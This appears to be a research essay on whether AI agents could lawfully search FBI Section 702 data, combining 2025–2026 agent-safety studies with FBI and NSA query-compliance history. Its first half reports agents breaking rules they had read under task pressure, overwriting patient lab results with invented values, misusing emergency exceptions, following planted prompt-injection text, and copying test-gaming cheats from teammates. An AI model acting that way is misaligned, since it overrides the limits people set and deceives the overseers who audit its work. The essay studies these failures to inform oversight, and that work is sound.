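In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models read a file with eight rules and then work through a long conversation about a software fault. Three of the rules required something, such as an incident number in every answer, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. When the context also contained descriptions of 20 extra tools, Mistral Large 3 gave the incident number every time, but it followed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at the fifth turn and 33 percent at the sixteenth.

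Three of the four models with detailed results showed this split, while Gemma 4 31B kept almost all the rules throughout. The amount of text mattered more than the number of turns, and repeating the rules restored compliance. Most of the models are now old, and the rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that serious prohibitions work the same way inside a model but has not tested whether they fade at the same speed.

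If they do, search logs could fail to show that an agent was breaking the rules. The FBI's duty to record the facts behind a search is a requirement, while the ban on searching solely for evidence of a crime is a prohibition. An agent in the same state as Mistral's model could write a justification for every search and still run forbidden ones.

A rule can also disappear when the software summarizes the working text to make room. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models with nine tasks. Each task began with a rule, such as not sending emails outside the company, and ended with a request to break it. An agent counted as violating the rule only if it issued a command with the forbidden effect.

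No model broke the rule while the full rule was in its context. After the context was summarized once, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59 percent. Chen had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in 38 percent of runs where the summary had omitted it and in none where the summary had kept it.

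Chen also gave summaries written by one model to agents that ran on another. Agents broke the rule in 7 to 13 percent of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33 to 93 percent when DeepSeek's model did. An agency could therefore choose a reliable model to do the searching and still get violations because a different model wrote the summaries.

Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database. Models refuse many harmful actions even without a rule. A purpose rule for searches is closer to the spending limit, because looking up a phone number is normally useful and is wrong only when the rule forbids it.

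Chen deliberately set the software to shorten the text heavily, so the 30 percent figure is probably too high for gentler settings. In a separate comparison, summaries of up to 300 words led to violations in 7 percent of runs, against 28 percent for summaries of 15 words. Violations in the main test fell to zero when the software put the exact rule back after every summary, which added only about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Keeping the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that such software usually preserves, had the same effect.

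*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that models proposed no unsafe actions in a check of 90 runs, and concludes that a missing rule did not by itself prove unsafe behavior. Chen's tasks all ended with a request for the forbidden action, and models that had never received a rule carried out 47 percent of those requests. So a missing rule does the most harm when the task gives the agent a reason to break it. Searches often do, since nearly every result contains another name the agent could look up.

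### Pressure to finish the task

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks where they can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 patients qualified. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 decided that the laboratory results of the other 25 were probably typing errors and overwrote them with invented values.

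The benchmark has 40 such scenarios. Each comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only mentions it. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more, meaning an intentional violation, counted as a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 failed in 21.2 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8 percent and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 percent. Grok 4.20 still failed in 56.4 percent of the runs that only mentioned the target.

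These models all have successors, but newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that the failure rate rose in four product families and fell in five. More reasoning does not reliably help either. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that advanced reasoning sped up the decline in safety, because models used it to construct justifications. In the handbook test, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged, and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

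*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of pressure more cleanly. It tested 12 models with downloadable weights in 97 workplace scenarios, for 13,968 runs in total. In these scenarios, the agent could finish the job only by changing something it had to leave alone, such as a payment that lacked a signature. The correct response was to do part of the job, then stop and report. Code checked the logs and the system's final state, and any change to the protected item counted as a violation.

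The researchers put the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. In some runs, they also had the software prompt the agent to finish the task and send it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule stood | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
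| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually read the document before breaking its rules. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's working text before the agent first used a work tool. A language model examined a sample of these runs and found that in 89 percent of them the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting. The agents usually went ahead because of the user's goal.

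Better guidance was a sensible remedy for the FBI's misunderstandings, but it would help less with an agent that copies out a rule and then breaks it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test designers chose clear rules and forced a conflict. Still, the table suggests that repeating the rule in every task, instead of relying on a manual, would be an easy improvement.

The averages also combine very different results. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7 percent. Lee and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models, so the averages are weak evidence about those. They also applied the pressure through prompts, but developers can train models to be persistent too. The paper cites an incident at OpenAI in which agents trained that way increasingly used forbidden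 methods when they could not solve their tasks.

When the normal route was blocked, agents most often used an emergency option to get around it, as they did in 52 of the 178 violations in the sample. In one run, Gemma 4 12B was given the task of paying out a research grant that lacked a second signature. It wrote that the emergency method was only for payments a bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the user's instruction included the same rule, the model followed it despite six reminders.

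An agent could similarly use the FBI's emergency exception to avoid the requirement for advance approval. It could claim the exception to finish its task instead of waiting hours for a supervisor, if the system didn't require a person to confirm the claim.

### Instructions inside the data

An agent reads its orders and its search results as one stream of text, so a sentence in a result, even an innocent one, can act as an order. In one handbook task, only two named people could authorize a dismissal, but the inbox contained a demand from a vice president who was not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined, including one where it had searched for the required authorization and found none. They list this as one of four recurring patterns but give no overall rate for it.

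Somebody can also plant such text on purpose, which security researchers call prompt injection. The only rates here that concern rules come from Chen, who planted text meant to make the summarizing model drop a rule. The planted text raised GLM-5.1's violation rate to 22 percent, from zero after ordinary summaries. The overall average obscures this increase, because agents broke the rule in 28 percent of runs with planted text and 30 percent after ordinary summaries. After Chen optimized the wording, the planted text worked on every model, and the violation rate for one that had resisted the original text rose from zero to 65 percent.

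This danger has no close parallel among human analysts, who may believe a lie in a target's email but are unlikely to take orders from it. Foreign spies write some of the messages in a Section 702 database, and they may guess that American software will read them. No published study appears to have measured how often planted text would get an agent to search for the wrong person.

### Right once and right every time

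An agent must follow a rule against improper searches every time, because 99 proper searches do not undo one improper one. For other work, such as proving a theorem, one success in four attempts can be enough, because people can check the proof and ignore the failed attempts. Researchers therefore report both "pass@4", the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in four tries, and "pass^4", the share on which it succeeds all four times.

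*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's accuracy on a single try can differ from its consistency. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

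These figures do not apply directly to agents that search data. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the errors involved pictures. Each question also needs only one answer, while an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

If an agent complies at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a violation with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent compliance per step, the probability of completing 50 steps without a violation is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. The last column below assumes, as before, one search every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day.

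| Compliance per search | 50-search tasks free of violations | Expected violations per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 86 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 9 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 1 |

Adding rules reduces compliance, just as adding steps does. *StateGate* (2026) derives that compliance falls exponentially as the number of rules grows, again assuming independence. An agent that follows each of five rules 99 percent of the time follows all five at a given step only about 95 percent of the time.

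There is evidence against the assumption that a model's errors are independent across repeated tries. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, asked each model 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in about 89 percent of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right all three times on about 70 percent of the questions and wrong all three times on fewer than one question. It was right all three times on 85 percent of the questions and wrong all three times on 20 questions.

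Errors of this kind cluster because the model repeatedly gets the same things wrong. If rule-breaking clusters too, more tasks will be free of violations than the table predicts and the rest will contain several each, but the expected number of violations per day will stay the same. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would catch few of these errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines consistency as succeeding or failing alike on repeated attempts, so an agent that breaks a rule every time counts as perfectly consistent.

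Very low violation rates are also hard to demonstrate. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but they calculate that its true violation rate could still be as high as 8.8 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one search in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a violation, and Lee and colleagues ran each model only 1,164 times.

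### No test of a legal purpose rule

No published test appears to apply a legal purpose rule to searches of a realistic database. MAC-Bench (Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from legal and regulatory documents, but it measures how agents respond to social pressure. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents in simulated business systems pass private facts only to the tools that need them. It tests sharing rather than searching, and the agents were not given the limits used to judge them.

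The existing results also cannot show how often agents would break rules in ordinary searches. Most tests that measure rule-breaking deliberately create a conflict between the rule and the task. A violation rate of 8.5 percent in such conflicts could mean very few violations a day or very many, depending on how often real searches involve a conflict, and nobody has published that figure. The rules in these tests are also mostly clear limits, whereas applying the query standard takes judgment.

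Designers could test whether an agent follows purpose limits without using secret data. They could fill a database with invented messages and ask the agent to search for the Ohio phone number, giving the analyst's reason, then the detective's, then the recruiter's. Only an agent that considered the purpose could run the first search and decline the other two. The test would also have to count proper searches that the agent failed to run. In the study by Lee and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, and some of its apparent compliance was inaction.

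The clear cases would be easy to grade, and the designers could start from the examples in the government's 2021 guidance. The designers would need several experienced reviewers to grade the borderline cases, and would have to publish how often those reviewers disagreed.

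## How defaults and batch searches multiply one mistake

Tests of AI agents usually count one decision at a time. But in many of the FBI's violations between 2019 and 2021, somebody chose a setting or justified a list, and the software applied that one choice to thousands of searches.

### Searching Section 702 data by accident

FBI staff used to run many of their searches in the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), which searched many separate datasets together. Until 2021, DIVS and the FBI's main surveillance database included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. An employee who only wanted to check a name against the Bureau's other files could therefore search intercepted messages by accident. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, NSD traced a significant number of violations to this setting, and the employees responsible did not know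 they were searching Section 702 data.

Better training on the query standard would have done little to help these employees. They did not know they were searching the database, so they could not have had a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence in it.

FBI witnesses told the inspector general that the designers included the data by default so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat. This is reasonable for any single search, because a missed warning can lead to deaths and an unneeded search often returns nothing. But the setting applied to everyone's searches, including the many that had nothing to do with foreign threats.

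The Justice Department's leaders had the FBI reverse the default, in DIVS in June 2021 and in the main database that August, so that users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. The FBI also developed a reminder for people who had not opted in, in case they had meant to. The inspector general found that the change eliminated most of the accidental searches. The FISC observed a "precipitous decline" in U.S. person queries over the next three months and saw no apparent explanation other than the new default.

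That probably overstates the default's effect. The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches in the same month that DIVS changed, and early 2021 had included some exceptionally large batches.

### One justification for 19,000 people

A batch job covers a whole list of names with one justification. FBI staff could therefore search for the more than 19,000 campaign donors, or for the people arrested during the 2020 protests, without considering whether each search was necessary. If somebody had to spend five minutes writing a reason for each of 19,000 names, the work would take almost 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. That effort alone would make most people ask whether they needed to search for everyone on the list.

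NSD's reviews found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs from 2019 through 2021. In 2021 NSD also found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, many of them from large batches. Over 90 percent of these errors were undermarks.

From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch that would result in 100 or more searches. This left a gap, since a user with 300 names could have split them into four lists of 75, although the inspector general does not report that anyone did. In September 2023 the FBI extended the requirement to every batch, whatever its size, and RISAA later made it law. NSD's figures show how rare batch jobs became:

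| Period | Approved batch jobs |
|---|---|
| March 2022 to February 2023 | 170 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 45 |
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 23 |

NSD reviews every batch job, and since September 2023 it has found only two searches in them that failed the query standard. That is a very large improvement, but it cannot all be attributed to the approval rule. The batch tool was part of DIVS, and the FBI removed all FISA data from that system in the same month that it extended the rule. Some users may have stopped running batches because they had lost the convenient way to do it. The number of batches had also fallen before then, from 53 in the autumn of 2022 to 11 in the summer of 2023.

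### What the yearly totals count

Batch searches also explain an unusual number in the public statistics. The table shows how many U.S. person queries the FBI ran in each twelve-month period ending in November. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the intelligence agencies' annual statistical reports. The later ones appear in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board issued without a vote.

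| Year | FBI U.S. person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The agencies' report for 2021 attributed most of that year's increase to several large batches in the first half. These contained about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. A small number of decisions more than tripled the national total.

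Searching for the victims of a foreign hacking campaign can be entirely proper, so the peak of three million is not a count of FBI violations, and neither are the later totals. In the year after RISAA, NSD audited about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as U.S. person queries and found 127 violations. The number audited is higher than the official total for either 2024 or 2025, partly because the official total counts each search term only once, however often people use it. The "U.S. person" is also often a company, and a search term can identify infrastructure inside the United States.

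A query also doesn't necessarily mean that someone read an American's messages. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* quotes a letter in which the FBI said that only 38 percent of the queries in 2024, and 28 percent in 2025, returned any Section 702 data.

The totals are still a useful rough measure of how many Americans' names and numbers the FBI searches for, if users label them correctly, but they don't measure misuse. The number fell by 96 percent between 2021 and 2022, much of it because unintended searches and a few huge batches disappeared. The change to the default cannot explain the later drop from 57,094 to 5,518, because the FBI had made it two years earlier. The oversight board's staff instead point to the work each query takes and employees' fear of discipline.

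### The alert list that ran every day

The NSA had similar trouble more than a decade earlier with a program that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The program operated under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]* explains, so its rules differed from Section 702's. The NSA could search the records only with a phone number for which it had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

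The NSA also had an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared this list with the new call records every day and notified analysts of any match. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) reports that on 15 January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the legal test. The software had been comparing unapproved numbers with the records every day since the court first authorized the program in May 2006, without an analyst having to make a new mistake each time.

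According to the NSA, some of its staff had believed that the restriction covered only "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases. The court found this explanation implausible, because the NSA chose where to store the records and so could have made the rule optional. The NSA had also wrongly told the court in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had passed the test, and it repeated versions of that description in all its later reports. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and none of them corrected it. In its *Memorandum of US* (2009), the U.S. government conceded that the descriptions were wrong and that the court's order had not permitted this use of the list.

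The NSA later admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, so the searches were hard to discover from the inside even though they ran daily. In February 2009 a wider review found another automated tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006.

Analysts also searched these records by accident. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the legal test, without knowing that they were searching the phone records. The NSA retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the records and acknowledge that they had done so. One analyst failed to install the new version and made more improper searches. Between December 2008 and January 2009, two analysts searched with 280 unapproved numbers despite the new version.

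An opt-in makes it harder to search a database by accident, but it does not check whether anyone has approved the number being searched. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused to accept new software as proof that the NSA had solved the problem. The court stopped ordinary searches of the records, allowed exceptions case by case or in an emergency, and required a sworn statement that any technical fixes had passed tests.

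### Prohibited searches of upstream data

The next NSA case did concern Section 702. Upstream collection from the internet's main cables used to pick up messages that merely mentioned a target's email address. It also picked up bundles of messages because one of them was to, from or about a target. A bundle could belong to an American who was not a target and include many purely domestic messages. In 2011 the FISC found the NSA's rules for this material inadequate. One of the new restrictions banned all searches of upstream internet data for known Americans.

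In October 2016 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that analysts had been breaking this ban much more often than it had previously disclosed. A narrow NSA inspector general's review of three months in 2015 had found violations, and preliminary results from other reviews suggested the problem was widespread. The numbers are redacted in the published opinion. The court accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" because the government had not mentioned the reviews at a hearing earlier that month.

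The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* describes the searches as inadvertent. The government told the court that human error was the main cause but that system design had contributed. Some tools searched several datasets at once and required analysts to opt out of upstream data. The court observed in its April 2017 opinion that an opt-in would have made compliance easier.

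The NSA built an opt-in for phone records in 2008, but the FBI did not adopt one for Section 702 data until four years after this opinion. Agencies evidently fixed this kind of default one system at a time, after each had caused violations. In March 2017, almost five months after its disclosure, the NSA was still identifying the tools that analysts used to search upstream data.

The NSA eventually stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, and it undertook to destroy the raw upstream internet data it had acquired up to 17 March 2017. The court then allowed analysts to search the narrower new collection for Americans under the usual conditions. This remedy meant giving up intelligence the NSA might have wanted, but it did not depend on finding every tool with a bad default, which the NSA had been struggling to do.

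### One user and 37 wrong labels

The FBI now makes far fewer errors, but they still cluster around individual users. In the year after RISAA, NSD found 66 undermarks, 37 of them by one user who relied on outdated guidance. In reviews of 18 field offices and a headquarters division, NSD found violations in 149 searches that the FBI had labelled as foreign. One user had run 43 of these to find spam and mark it as reviewed. Those searches were sensible but had no foreign intelligence purpose, and the FISC has since approved an exception for searches of this kind.

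Each user had probably made one mistake and repeated it consistently. A manager who assumed 66 employees were careless might order more training for everyone, but correcting one person's guidance would have prevented more than half of the undermarks.

Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched the FBI's Section 702 data that year, so one person's outdated guidance affected a small part of the work. If AI agents shared one guidance file with an outdated paragraph, they would all start from that paragraph.

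Tool settings carry the same risk. Suppose a developer builds a search tool that leaves out Section 702 data unless the agent asks for it. Another developer then writes a standard search command for all the agents and, to save a step, has it include the data by default. Agents now have to opt out again instead of opting in, and the log records thousands of them as having chosen to include the data. The protection works only if each agent makes that choice separately for each search.

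An agent does not need a batch tool either, because it could search for 19,000 donors one at a time. This would take about 53 hours at the earlier assumption of one search every ten seconds. RISAA's batch rule applies to "batch job technology (or successor tool)", and it is unclear whether that would include a loop of single searches. This might not matter much for terms labelled as American, because the law requires approval for each of those anyway, but terms labelled as foreign have no such protection outside a batch. A rule that counted all searches made for the same reason would cover both the loop and the batch tool.

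### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team also read each other's work, so an error can spread after work begins. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents solved programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code specially to pass a test and had to stop and report any task they could not complete properly. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

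Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record that listed its teammates' code and showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating was also common in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the shared instructions, which told agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The sentence was true and did not cancel the rule against cheating. It closely resembles a bad default, because its writer would have had no reason to expect a violation.

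Catching one agent's cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Early warnings worked better. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record did not mark the code as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest agent and 2 after warnings from two.

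Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Agents in the same group also do not all fail together. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that false proofs spread through a shared library, but most of the agents did not cheat.

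All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Correct answers always failed, which is harsher than ordinary work. Applying the results to searches of intelligence data is therefore an inference. Still, a case file that lists earlier searches and their approvals would look much like the shared record. If a lawyer had mistakenly approved the search for Dan's running club, agents that read the file later might treat the approval as a precedent. Marking the approval as an error might not be enough, so it may be safer to remove it from what the agents read. Vaid has not tested that remedy.

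### What 10,000 similar searches can show

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehavior may be correlated across copies of a model. This affects how much an agency can learn from a large number of searches. Suppose agents run 10,000 searches in 100 groups of 100, and the searches in each group share a prompt. Survey statisticians use a number called the design effect to measure how much information such grouping loses:

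design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of searches in a group, and r is the correlation between errors in the same group. An r of 0 means that one violation does not help predict errors in the group's other searches, while an r of 1 means that the searches in a group are either all right or all wrong.

Suppose r = 0.5 and 1 percent of all searches break the rule. If an auditor finds one violation, the chance that another search from the same group is also a violation is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50 percent. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 searches provide about as much information about the violation rate as 10,000 / 50.5 ≈ 198 independent ones.

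| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and no published study appears to have measured r for agents that search data. But even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in a log, halves the information in groups of this size.

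If an auditor found violations in 1 percent of 10,000 independent searches, the true rate would probably lie between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. If the searches came in groups and carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 percent. Grouping also makes testing before deployment take longer. Showing that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 searches requires 3,000 clean trials if they are independent, but roughly 150,000 if they come in such groups.

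More searches under the same prompts would therefore add little information, much less than searches under different prompts would. Checking one search from each of the 100 groups would provide about half as much information as checking all 10,000.

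## Searches that were not recorded as searches

An auditor can check only the searches that appear in a log. Until early 2025, a feature of the FBI's main Section 702 database let staff pick out the messages of people in contact with a target without the system recording it. The FBI had not regarded this as a query, but NSD, the Justice Department division that audits queries, later concluded that it was one. An AI agent may take several steps of this kind in a single task.

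### The participants filter

A user of the filter first chose a case file or a target's account, such as an email address, from a menu or with a search bar. The system then listed the "participants", the people who had communicated with the target, and showed how often each appeared in the results. The user then selected a participant and read that person's messages.

In the earlier example, the analyst could have chosen the foreign officer's account, found the Ohio number in the list, and opened the messages between the officer and the number's owner. An ordinary search for the same number would have required a U.S. person label, a written statement of facts and advance approval, none of which the filter required.

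NSD learned of the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during reviews and training. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that they have periodically identified database functions that lead to violations. An audit of the query log alone would have missed the filter, because using it left no entries.

NSD promptly told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which ordered further reports in September 2024. NSD's lawyers observed the filter and consulted the FBI's technical and legal staff. In February 2025 they told the court that selecting a participant ran a new query of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. NSD had the FBI switch off the filter. The court described the case in its opinion of 18 March 2025, which the government published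 that September.

The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that it logs each use as a query and shows the standard prompts. NSD accepted the new version later in 2025, and the FBI switched it back on.

The repair could not restore missing records of earlier searches. To judge one of those searches, an auditor needs to know who ran it, which participant they selected and why. NSD told the court that it did not "presently have access to historical data" on the filter and was asking what other records the FBI might have kept. Even a technical record of each selection would not have included the reason, and the inspector general notes that staff may not remember why they ran a search weeks or months earlier.

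### Whether a narrower search is harmless

NSD thought that "most, but not necessarily all" uses of the filter would have met the query standard if the first search did. The analyst could already read everything in the officer's mailbox. The filter only reduced the number of messages, and reading 30 relevant messages is less intrusive than reading 10,000 to find them.

This is a good argument about tailoring, but the standard also requires a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence, and a smaller set of messages is less likely to contain any. Suppose 2 percent of the 10,000 messages in the officer's mailbox contain foreign intelligence. A search of the whole mailbox is certain to find some. If those messages were spread at random, 30 messages from one contact would have about a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of including at least one. In practice, they would probably come from a few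 contacts, and the chance of finding any among messages from the officer's dentist would be close to zero.

The filter also made Americans' messages easier to find. An analyst reading 10,000 messages might never reach the 30 from one American, but the filter showed those 30 together.

NSD's argument concerns only the query standard. NSD also concluded that the filter had probably run U.S. person queries, and that these would have broken the separate rules on approval, written reasons and records. It recognized that some might have been either sensitive queries, such as searches for politicians, or searches solely for evidence of a crime. It found no information that anyone had run such searches, but this is only weak reassurance because there was no log.

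Critics focus on the broken safeguards. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the FBI systematically violated RISAA and that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 is probably unknowable. Its briefing *FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches* (2026) describes 2023 as the last year for which the government might have provided complete data. The 2023 data may also be incomplete, since the inspector general does not say when the filter was introduced.

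The critics are right about the count. If 1,500 users, the low end of the FBI's range, had each used the filter on one new American a month, they would have added 18,000 search terms to the official 2024 total of 5,518. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one could be far lower. Even at that rate, the total would have been far below the nearly three million of 2021, so the long decline is probably real, though the size of the later drop is much less certain.

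NSD found that over 99 percent of the FBI's labelled U.S. person queries met the query standard in the year after RISAA, but that figure excludes the filter's unlogged queries. NSD may well be right that most of those would also have met the standard, but nobody can now check.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

When the FISC renewed the program's certification on 17 March 2026, it objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The opinion is secret, so the public knows about it from press reports, many based on anonymous sources, and from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress.

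According to those talking points, the court found that a "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and the government had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problem. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* also relays a *New York Times* account of the court's reasoning, which Nextgov/FCW had not independently confirmed. In that account, an analyst who searches for a foreign target and then narrows the results to an American's messages has in effect run a U.S. person query, and agencies must redesign their tools accordingly.

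If the *Times* account is right, the ruling goes further than NSD did in 2025. NSD had emphasized that the software searched the raw data again, so a filter that only rearranged results already on the screen might have fallen outside that reasoning. Under the reported ruling, the test is whether the analyst ends up with one American's messages.

A *Washington Post* article, reprinted in the *Daily Herald* as *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, quotes a source who said the government had not counted uses of the filters because it had not regarded them as queries. By then the government had already accepted that the participants filter ran queries. It must therefore have distinguished that filter from the others, but the published accounts do not explain how.

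The Brennan Center infers from the press reports that the FBI used a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The rebuilt participants filter may also have been among the tools the court considered. The *Post* describes the proposed approach as a way to strengthen Americans' privacy, so the court may have rejected an inadequate protection rather than exposed a deliberate evasion.

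Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who supports the program, told the *Post* that the ruling was a sign oversight was working. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that the FBI "continues to hide how many queries it's running on Americans". The reports support the claim that the counts were incomplete but do not establish that anyone meant to hide the numbers.

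The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*. No published report appears to give the outcome.

Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) warns that some reports have confused this ruling with a classified legal interpretation of Section 702 that Senator Ron Wyden, a long-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has complained about. According to the magazine's sources, his complaint concerns a different opinion.

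### The fight over its release

Senate Intelligence Committee leaders Tom Cotton and Mark Warner asked the administration to release the March ruling within 15 days, in time for the Senate's debate on renewal. The request was not binding. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Cotton had objected when the Senate tried to pass a short extension of the law that included Senator Ron Wyden's requirement to declassify the opinion. Wyden's office reported in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that the administration let the 15 May date pass. In June, Wyden (2026) urged other senators to read a classified letter describing the opinion.

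The law requires the government to declassify significant FISC opinions, and the 180-day deadline for this one passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported the delay almost two weeks later in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. They accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. WIRED first reported the letter, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). In WIRED's account, the filters let analysts extract Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

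The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act. On 24 November, 72 days after the deadline, EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for failing to respond. The opinion was still secret then, and no release has been reported since. So Congress is considering whether to restore Section 702 while the public cannot read the court's latest view of what counts as a search.

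### What counts as a query in an agent's work

The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" unminimized data about Americans' communications from a storage system. The FBI's procedures extend this definition to any unminimized Section 702 data in an FBI system. Both definitions cover messages and their metadata, such as who wrote to whom. A step an AI agent takes is therefore a query under the FBI's rules if it uses a term to retrieve anything from unminimized Section 702 data in an FBI system.

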